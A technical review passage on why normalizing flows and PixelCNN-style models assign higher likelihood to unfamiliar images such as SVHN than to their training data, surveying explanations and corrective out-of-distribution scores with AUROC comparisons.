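Nalisnick and colleagues trained one small Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They used each model to score test images from its training dataset and from a different dataset with the same image size. For comparison, they also trained a Glow on each of these other datasets. The table gives average bits per dimension (lower means more likely).

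| Training data | Outliers | Inlier score | Outlier score | Outlier score after training on the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.46 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 | 1.26 |

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gives SVHN's images of house numbers an average log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than that of held-out CIFAR-10 images. The whole distribution of scores shifts, so a few extreme images don't explain the gap. Glow also gives SVHN higher likelihoods than held-out CelebA images after training on CelebA, and gives SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher likelihoods than held-out ImageNet images after training on ImageNet. However, a Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN.

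Kirichenko and colleagues measured the AUROC of raw likelihood for two flows. NotMNIST contains pictures of letters.

| Training data | Outliers | Real NVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.72 | 0.80 |
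| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, the house number outranks the inlier in about 94 of 100 random pairs.

Autoregressive models can also assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, and their histograms show generally higher log-likelihoods for outliers than for inliers in both cases. They published no averages for these models. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the house numbers in SVHN, the AUROC is probably about 0.17. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) lists it as 0.83, which would mean fairly good detection, but the row is probably reversed, because it also gives 1.00 for images of a single colour and 0.00 for fine-grained noise,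 the opposite of how such models usually behave.

Single-colour images are the extreme case. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave a plain grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, far better than any photograph, and gave random noise 15.8. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows did not help, and neither would stopping training early, because SVHN scored better than CIFAR-10 from the start of training.

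Nalisnick and colleagues also examined the two parts of a flow's log-likelihood. The density of the latent representation z was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the log-determinant was much higher and outweighed this difference. To test whether the log-determinant caused the failure, they trained a Glow whose coupling layers only shift values, so that its log-determinant is the same for every input. SVHN still had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 under this model.

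### The variance argument

This constant-volume Glow is simple enough to analyse. Let p* be the distribution of the inliers, q that of the outliers and p the model's density. Suppose that both datasets have the same mean x₀. Expanding log p(x) around x₀ to second order, the constant terms cancel and the first-order terms average to zero, which leaves

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

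Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the density curves downwards around x₀, as it does near a peak, the dataset with the smaller spread lies closer to the peak and has a higher average log-likelihood.

For the constant-volume Glow, and with the covariances between pixels set to zero, the right-hand side becomes

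(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_c − W_c)

where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, c runs over the three colour channels and α_c depends on the network's weights. V_c and W_c are the variances of the inliers and outliers in channel c, summed over all pixel positions. For CIFAR-10 the three sums are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, and for SVHN they are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. Every difference is positive, and so is every α_c² except in degenerate cases, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. This fits the failure of both longer training and averaging over models.

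Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Two further predictions of this argument hold. A model trained on ImageNet, which has the largest variance of the datasets they compared, assigns higher likelihood to the others. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, raises the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

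This explanation is incomplete. The expansion is accurate only near x₀, and real images lie far from the average image. A larger problem is that the formula ignores the covariances between pixels. It therefore gives the same answer for SVHN as for meaningless noise with the same variance at each pixel, even though smoothness strongly affects the likelihoods these models assign. The derivation also does not cover an ordinary Glow model, whose log-determinant varies from image to image.

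### The typical set

Even a perfect model can assign higher density to outliers than to inliers if the outliers are less spread out. Suppose inliers follow a standard Gaussian, the model matches it exactly, and outliers follow a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. In one dimension, the average log-density under the model is −1.42 for inliers and −1.04 for outliers. With 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference of 0.375 grows to 1,152 nats, and practically every outlier outranks every inlier.

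High-dimensional geometry is responsible. The log-density of a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian is

log p(z) = −(3,072/2) ln(2π) − ‖z‖²/2

where ‖z‖ is the distance of z from the origin. At the mode, z = 0, the log-density is about −2,823. For a random draw, ‖z‖² is the sum of 3,072 squares that average one each, so it is close to 3,072 and the log-density is close to −2,823 − 1,536 = −4,359. Samples vary around this value with a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. The mode has e^1,536 times the density of a usual sample, but nobody will ever draw a point near it.

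The region near the mode has high density but too little volume to contain many samples. Halving the usual distance from the origin multiplies the density by e^1,152, but halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2^3,072, or about e^2,129, which far outweighs the gain in density. Nearly all samples therefore fall in a thin shell of radius √3,072, or about 55.4, which is the distribution's typical set. By a standard bound that Osada and colleagues quote, fewer than one sample in two million lies closer to the origin than 49.6 or farther than 60.7.

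Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) and Nalisnick and colleagues, in a second paper (2019), explained the failure by proposing that images of house numbers may lie outside the typical set, in a region of high density but tiny total probability. That would also explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate a house number, even though it assigns such images high likelihoods.

The geometry is sound, but two observations limit what it explains. Osada and colleagues measured ‖z‖ for SVHN images in a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and found values clustered around 55.4. These house-number images lie on the same latent-space shell as the inliers, and a detector based on distance from the shell reached an AUROC of only 0.48. Kirichenko and colleagues add that every kind of high-dimensional distribution has a gap between dense and typical regions. This gap allows atypical images to have high density,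 but it doesn't explain why natural images such as faces and house numbers are the ones that do.

Zhang and colleagues also object to defining familiar data as the typical set. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵, but there are so many such sequences that a typical result has about 75 heads. Replacing one of these sequences in the typical set with all heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high total probability cannot justify calling all heads an outlier.

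### How coupling layers come to predict any image

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flow for the reason. An affine coupling layer changes the masked pixels x_b to z_b = (x_b + t) · exp(s). Their explanation runs as follows:

1. The layer adds the sum of its log-scales s to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales.
2. A large scale also magnifies x_b + t. If the result is far from zero, the density of z falls.
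3. The layer can afford a large scale only if x_b + t is already small, which means that −t has to be a close prediction of the masked pixels.
4. The likelihood of an image is therefore high whenever the layers predict its masked pixels well, whether or not it resembles the training images.

If a single layer's predictions typically miss by e, the best scale is about 1/e, and each transformed value contributes −ln e to the log-likelihood. Halving the typical error therefore adds ln 2 nats, or one bit, per value. Glow's log-likelihood is 1.08 bits per dimension higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, roughly what one would expect if its errors on SVHN were half as large.

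The layers can predict masked pixels in two ways. The first is to use neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours and stay visible under both checkerboard and channel masks. The network's scales were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour, where copying a neighbour is almost always right. In a small Real NVP trained only on clothing, the layers predicted the masked pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothes.

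The second, less obvious way is for one coupling layer to encode information that a later layer uses to make its prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation. They trained a Real NVP on clothing images, with three coupling layers and a horizontal mask, which hides the whole top or bottom half of the picture and so removes most of the useful neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second predicted the top half almost perfectly, even for digits. No network trained on clothing could work out the top of a handwritten 7 from its bottom half alone. The second layer could do so because the first had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues expect co-adaptation to occur with ordinary masks too, although the horizontal mask makes it easier to see.

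The latent representations support the same explanation. When z was averaged over 40 draws of dequantization noise, the outline of an MNIST digit was visible in the z of a flow trained on clothing. In another test, researchers took a flow trained on CelebA, redrew the latent values for a 10 × 10 square in the middle of an image and inverted the flow. A face appeared in the square, while the rest of the image was almost unchanged, whether it was a face, a house number or a CIFAR-10 picture. The flow had learned enough about faces to generate one, but most of its mapping from image to noise was not specific to faces.

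Maximum likelihood training does little to stop a flow from assigning high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, another density matches it on every training image, and so has the same training likelihood, but is arbitrarily high on the outliers. Flows do have the capacity to separate datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a Real NVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly, but it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

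### Changing the masks, the network and the input

If local prediction and co-adaptation cause the failure, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in Real NVPs of the same size, with eight coupling layers and no squeeze. One, which they call a cycle-mask, divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the one before, so information about a quadrant must pass through the others before it can help predict that quadrant again.

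| Mask | Trained on Fashion-MNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | outliers score higher | outliers score higher |
| Horizontal | outliers higher on average, but less so | outliers higher on average, but less so |
| Cycle | inliers higher on average | outliers still slightly higher |

They also put a bottleneck in the networks that compute s and t, a pair of layers that squeezes the features into l numbers and expands them again. With a small l, the network can't pass on enough detail to reproduce its input. On Fashion-MNIST, a bottleneck of 100 reversed the ranking, though the likelihoods of clothing and digits still overlapped considerably. Bottlenecks of 50 and 10 gave clothing much higher likelihoods than digits. As l shrank, the likelihood of the digits fell while that of the clothing stayed about the same. On CelebA, reducing l from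 150 to 30 improved the ranking, but SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

Kirichenko and colleagues plotted these results as histograms without giving AUROC, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other methods' improvements. They did report AUROC for a more drastic change, training the flow on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. The classifier, an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, turned each picture into 1,792 numbers.

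| Training data | Outliers | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. But the detector that works on features also relies on a classifier that had already learned to tell many kinds of object apart.

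Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar view in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*. They found that a flow's likelihood depends mostly on low-level features, which different image datasets share. They attribute part of the effect to convolutions, whose small filters favour local patterns. Zhang and colleagues recount that replacing Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones improved detection on difficult pairs but worsened the likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues' changes to the layers also made the fit somewhat less accurate, so the shortcuts that hurt detection evidently help flows model images.

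### Image complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, connected the failure to image complexity. They measured complexity by the size of the image after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file, and found that simpler images get higher likelihoods. SVHN images are mostly smooth, which makes them simpler than the highly textured images in CIFAR-10.

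A short calculation makes the role of complexity precise. For inliers from P, outliers from Q and a model density p, the average gap in log-likelihood is

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL[Q ‖ p] − KL[P ‖ p] + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used this identity in 2022 to explain the failure. A detector needs the gap to be positive. If the inliers are more varied than the outliers, H(Q) − H(P) is negative, and the model has to fit the outliers badly enough to make up for it.

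The Glow scores allow a rough estimate of both effects. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN images, and one trained on CIFAR-10 scores 3.46 on its own test images. If these scores approximate the entropies of the two datasets, SVHN is simpler by 1.41 bits. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scores 2.39 on SVHN, so unfamiliarity adds only 0.33 bits. Under that model, SVHN therefore scores 1.08 bits lower than CIFAR-10, which means it gets a higher likelihood. For Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the same calculation gives 1.70 bits for simplicity and 0.57 for unfamiliarity.

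A model can assign higher density to house numbers than to familiar images and still not generate them, because SVHN images occupy such a small region. Over a whole image, 0.33 bits per dimension is about 707 nats, and the region's total probability under the model is only about e^−707.

Osada and colleagues propose a mechanism for flows. They start from the local Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances in a small region, and the probability P(B) of a small ball B around z. With complexity C(x) defined as the compressed size of the image divided by its number of values, their hypothesis is

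(ε²/L²) · (1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁ · exp(C(x))

where ε is the radius of the ball and C₁ a constant. As an image becomes simpler, the right-hand side shrinks. To keep the left-hand side below it, P(B) can grow, which places z in a denser region nearer the origin, or L can grow, which leaves room for a larger log-determinant. Both would raise the likelihood.

They derived a version of the inequality for Gaussian data and relied on experiments for the general case. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging over blocks of pixels and more complex by adding noise, and they built a second set from averaged noise. Simpler images had a smaller ‖z‖ in all five flows tested, and a larger log-determinant in the three flows where it can vary. On this account, SVHN lands on the shell of radius 55.4 by coincidence, because its simplicity offsets the increase in ‖z‖ from its unfamiliarity. Images simpler than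 SVHN's fall inside the shell.

The experiments are stronger evidence for the pattern than for its cause. The inequality limits what the flow can do with a simple image, but it does not force z towards the origin. Osada and colleagues also argue that coupling layers can't be the root cause, because PixelCNN has none and fails in the same way. Co-adaptation between coupling layers therefore can't be the complete explanation, but local prediction could still be a cause, since PixelCNN also predicts each pixel largely from its neighbours and does this best in smooth areas.

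### Model error or a property of the data

Zhang and colleagues argue that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would not assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, a question that complexity and typicality do not settle. Nobody would expect the process that produced CIFAR-10 to generate a house number, even in infinitely many samples, so the true density of house numbers should be zero. For a perfect model, KL[Q ‖ p] in the identity above would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could outweigh it. High likelihoods for SVHN would therefore have to come from errors in the model.

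A model can assign outliers higher likelihood than inliers even when its error is tiny by the usual measures. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million possible inliers, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that moves 1% of the probability from the inliers to the outliers gives each outlier a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each inlier only 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every outlier now outranks every inlier, but the average negative log-likelihood of the inliers has risen by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.8155. With 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% is enough, and the loss rises by about 0.0001 nats. Neither measuring held-out likelihood nor inspecting samples would reveal the problem. Smooth images, like those in SVHN, are far fewer than textured ones, so SVHN may well occupy a small enough region for this to happen.

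Zhang and colleagues also show that if the two distributions do overlap, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could detect outliers better than the true one. To demonstrate the second point, they treated a published Glow as the true distribution and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second Glow fit worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. They see these consequences as a reason to doubt that the distributions overlap in the usual benchmarks.

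Zhang and colleagues assume that the true density of the outliers is zero, which they acknowledge cannot be tested. The experiments with masks and bottlenecks support this assumption indirectly, because changing the network changed the ranking, which would not happen if the ranking came from the data alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of a set of outliers, and the likelihood of the inliers did not fall. This suggests that equally accurate models without that particular fault exist, but ordinary training does not find them. On this account, complexity helps explain where the errors occur, and local prediction explains how the network makes them.

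Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Rescaling the data changes every density by the same factor, but other invertible changes of variables can also reorder the scores. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. The density over side length is 1 for every square. The density over area y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 for a square with a side of 0.1 metres and 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9 metres. Both descriptions are valid, but these two squares have equal scores under the first and a ninefold difference under the second.

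Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density keeps zero density under any change of coordinates, so true outliers still rank lowest. This argument holds for a perfect model of inliers that never overlap with the outliers, but not for an ordinary flow, which gives every image some positive density. Still, coordinates cannot be the whole explanation for the failure on images, because PixelCNN also ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values leaves their probabilities unchanged.

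### Tabular data

Tabular data, such as sensor readings or medical records, are useful for testing these explanations because they usually have fewer dimensions than images and no neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues used two physics datasets, training on one class and treating the other as outliers. AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so familiar inputs tended to rank above outliers in every test.

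Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection*, ran a much larger comparison on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained a NICE flow with ten coupling layers on half of the normal data and tested it on the other half and the anomalies. They compared its raw likelihood with 13 other detectors, repeated every test ten times and kept each method's settings the same across datasets. The table shows the flow and its three strongest competitors by AUROC.

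| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean rank out of 14 | Share of datasets ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, raw likelihood | 0.858 | 3.74 | 6% |
| DRL | 0.836 | 5.04 | 9% |
| ICL | 0.821 | 5.70 | 26% |
| LOF | 0.817 | 6.11 | 26% |

Kim and colleagues chose the settings by average AUROC on these same datasets, which probably flatters every method somewhat.

They also looked for datasets on which the flow failed outright and found none, but their definition of failure is strict. A dataset counts only if most competitors beat the flow and the smallest of their leads exceeds a threshold, which they varied from 0.3 to 0.6, so a single competitor that is only slightly better than the flow can keep a dataset from counting. On the yeast dataset, where the flow did relatively badly, the smallest lead was 0.02. The average ranks are therefore better evidence than the absence of failures.

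The flow also did best among seven neural detectors on nine of ten datasets of image and text features, consistent with the EfficientNet results. On the tenth, a set of film reviews, its AUROC was 0.50, but no other method exceeded 0.54.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images partly to the number of dimensions. They prove that if the dimensions are independent and the inliers' extra entropy exceeds KL[Q ‖ P], the outliers' expected advantage can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, as in the Gaussian example. To test this, they reduced images to fewer components and trained a Real NVP with fully connected networks on those components.

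| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Reducing the number of dimensions weakened the effect in both directions, but images of house numbers still had higher likelihoods than the inliers with only 30 components. High dimensionality enlarges an advantage that simpler images already have. Kim and colleagues also point to correlation as a difference between images and tables. Pixels are all of one type and strongly related to their neighbours, whereas the columns of a table often measure unrelated things, so a coupling layer has fewer generic shortcuts to learn from a table. They expect raw likelihood to be less reliable on tables with many strongly related columns,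 such as genetic data.

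## Scores that correct the raw likelihood

Most corrections keep the trained model and replace log p(x) with another score. The standard hard case is a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, where raw likelihood does far worse than chance. A correction should also preserve good results on easy pairs, such as SVHN inliers with CIFAR-10 outliers, because nobody knows in advance which kind of outlier will appear.

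The most useful comparisons apply several scores to the same trained flow. Three papers do this, and each also proposes its own score: *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) and *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026).

### The typicality test

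If outliers can have unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, a detector can flag both. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a group of M inputs belongs to the model's typical set. Their score is the distance between the group's average negative log-likelihood and its expected value:

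score = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

H is the model's entropy. They estimate it by averaging the negative log-likelihood over the training set, which gave markedly better detection than averaging over samples from the model. They set the threshold as follows:

1. Draw M inputs at random from a held-out set of inliers and compute their score.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Use the 99th percentile of these scores as the threshold.

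All of this happens before the detector goes into use. At test time, the only real cost is one density evaluation per input.

The test assumes that outliers have a different average likelihood from inliers. Averaging over a group of M samples makes this difference easier to detect, because the random spread of the average shrinks with the square root of M. The table gives the share of outlier groups that the test caught, with false alarms on at most 5% of inlier groups.

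| Model | Training data | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the likelihoods of the letters and the clothing have almost the same distribution, so larger groups do not help. The same happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, where the outliers were even closer to the expected value than the inliers.

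A detector usually has to evaluate one input at a time, which is harder. For single images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79. The test ranked CIFAR-10's own images with plain backgrounds, which have unusually high likelihoods, as the most suspicious. With CelebA as the outliers, AUROC fell to 0.42, below chance, because the faces' likelihoods cluster near the middle of the CIFAR-10 range.

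A related test measures how far the length of the latent representation z is from √D, the radius of the shell that contains nearly all Gaussian samples. Its performance seems to depend on the flow. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Kim and Yoon obtained an AUROC of 0.93 for single images with a residual flow. With Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues had caught only 9% of outlier groups of two images and 35% of groups of 25.

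Other methods extract more information from the same model. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) also examines how neighbouring values in the latent representation depend on each other. It reports an average AUROC of 0.98 with groups of five, compared with 0.65 for the typicality test. *Model-Agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Combined Statistical Tests* combines typicality with a classical test based on the gradient of the log-likelihood. The combination is more accurate overall and works with any differentiable generative model, but it requires a gradient for each input.

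### Likelihood ratios and file size

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that background statistics can dominate the likelihood of an autoregressive model. They therefore compare the model's density p with that of a second, background model p_b:

score = log p(x) − log p_b(x)

A low score marks an outlier. The method assumes that the log-likelihood is the sum of a background part and a part for the content that matters. If both models give the background the same log-likelihood, subtracting one model's total from the other's removes the background part.

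The background model can be a copy of the original network trained on corrupted inliers. Kim and Yoon change each pixel with probability 0.2, which should damage the content more than the general statistics of the image. The method requires training a second model and evaluating a second density at test time. Ren and colleagues report significantly better detection on images and genetic sequences.

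Serrà and colleagues correct for image complexity with a general-purpose file compressor, which needs no training:

score = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x)/D

L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits, and a high score marks an outlier. The first term is the image's bits per dimension under the model. For example, consider two invented 32 × 32 colour images scored by a model trained on CIFAR-10:

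| | Frog (inlier) | House number (outlier) |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension under the model | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| PNG file size | 2,304 bytes | 1,536 bytes |
| PNG bits per dimension | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrected score | −2.5 | −1.6 |

The house number's log-likelihood is about 2,342 nats higher, so raw likelihood ranks the frog as more suspicious. The correction reverses the order, because a compressor built on the model would save 2.5 bits per value over PNG on the frog but only 1.6 on the house number.

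This correction is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L bits for an image behaves like a model that gives the image a probability of 2^−L. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the compressor as a universal model, whose high probability for simple images offsets the trained model's inflated likelihood.

The correction works best if the model uses fewer bits than the compressor by a similar margin on all inliers, which may not be the case. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane in a clear sky takes 2.0 bits per dimension under the model and 3.0 as a PNG. Its score is −1.0, so it looks more suspicious than the house number. The method also needs a suitable compressor, which may not exist for less common kinds of data.

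The table compares AUROC for both methods across the three studies.

| Inliers | Outliers | Study | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Kim and Yoon | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.11 | – | 0.78 |
| CelebA | SVHN | Kim and Yoon | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
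| CelebA | SVHN | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.18 | – | 0.08 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Kim and Yoon | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.98 | – | 0.73 |

The complexity correction gives fairly consistent results on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, but two studies contradict each other on CelebA and SVHN. Both studies resized the images to 32 × 32 and used PNG, so the difference may come from the different types of flow they used. Results for the likelihood ratio vary widely even on the standard hard pair.

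Both corrections can also fail on dataset pairs where raw likelihood already works. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that these methods "overfit" to the well-known failures of raw likelihood, since earlier comparisons often left out the pairs it handles well.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues start from the puzzle that a model can give outliers high density and still never generate them. Probability is roughly density times volume, so this can happen if the high-density region is extremely thin.

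They illustrate it with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The inliers form a flat sheet, with standard deviations σ, σ and ε, where ε is much smaller than σ. The outliers form a filament far away, with standard deviations ε, σ and ε. Let σ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, and give the filament a probability of one in a million:

- The density at the centre of each group is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its standard deviations.
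- For the sheet, this is about 1/10⁻⁷ = 10⁷.
- For the filament, it is 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹⁴ = 10⁸.

The centre of the filament has ten times the density of the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the filament because the sheet covers a volume ten million times as large.

The sheet and the filament differ in local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which the data can vary around a point. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the filament, although both lie in three-dimensional space. LID also describes how quickly the probability inside a small ball around the point grows with the ball's radius. If the ball is wider than ε, doubling its radius roughly doubles the probability inside it on the filament and quadruples it on the sheet. High density together with a low LID therefore suggests a thin region with little probability.

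To estimate the LID of an image x from a trained flow, Kamkari and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Map x to its latent representation z.
2. Compute the full Jacobian of the generative direction at z, which describes how the image changes when each noise value changes slightly.
3. Compute the singular values of this matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches space along D perpendicular directions.
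4. Count the singular values above a threshold τ.

If the singular values were 2.1, 0.8 and 0.00001 and τ were 0.01, the estimate would be 2. An invertible flow has no singular values of zero, so strictly every point has dimension D, but in practice many of the values are so small that changing the noise in those directions hardly affects the image.

No single τ worked for every dataset, so Kamkari and colleagues chose τ to match the results of local principal component analysis (PCA) on training images. Local PCA estimates the dimension of the region around an image from its nearest neighbours. It cannot replace the flow in the detector, because an outlier has no suitable neighbours in the training data.

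The detector then applies two thresholds:

| Log-likelihood | LID | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| low | any | outlier |
| high | low | outlier |
| high | high | inlier |

AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and from 0.07 to 0.95 on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. It stayed at 0.99 for SVHN inliers and CIFAR-10 outliers, but was only 0.66 for CIFAR-10 inliers and CelebA outliers. The complexity correction scored higher than this method on Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters (0.94 against 0.86).

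These figures probably overstate what a user could achieve. With two thresholds, many combinations give the same false-alarm rate, and the AUROC calculation uses the one that catches the most outliers. A user would need labelled outliers to find that combination. The resulting AUROC also cannot fall below that of raw likelihood, because setting the LID threshold to zero turns off the second condition.

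The detector is also computationally demanding. It has to compute and decompose the full Jacobian for every input, because the shortcut for quickly computing a coupling flow's determinant does not provide the singular values. Bomatter and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for modern flows trained by flow matching.

### A goodness-of-fit test on the latent representation

Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method by Bomatter and colleagues, uses a continuous normalizing flow. A network specifies how an input should move at each moment on its way to noise, and a numerical solver follows the path. If the flow fits the inliers, the D values in an inlier's latent representation should look like D independent draws from a standard Gaussian. SITN tests whether the values for a single input look like such draws.

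Jiang and colleagues had also compared latent representations with a Gaussian, but they needed a group of inputs. SITN treats the 3,072 latent values of one image as the sample and computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the values have the right distribution:

A = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest latent value, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and i runs from 1 to D. A is large if the values have the wrong mean, spread or shape.

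The other statistic tests for correlation between the values. It uses the power spectrum of z, which measures how strongly z varies at each frequency:

C = (standard deviation of the power spectrum) / (mean of the power spectrum)

For independent Gaussian noise, C is about 1. Repeating patterns concentrate power in a few frequencies and make C larger.

Two artificial examples show why both statistics are useful. A latent vector of 3,072 ones has length √3,072, exactly the radius of the Gaussian shell, but A is very large because the values do not vary. If 3,072 perfectly Gaussian values are sorted in ascending order, A is small, but C is large because neighbouring values are almost equal.

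SITN combines the statistics by finding the share of held-out inliers with a smaller A and the share with a smaller C, then taking the larger share. Calibration on inliers also lets the user control the false-alarm rate. A poorly fitted flow makes the detector miss more outliers but does not raise this rate.

The table gives AUROC. DoSE, an earlier method, computes an input's log-likelihood, latent density and log-determinant, estimates how common each value is among inliers, and combines the estimates.

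| Inliers | Outliers | Raw likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
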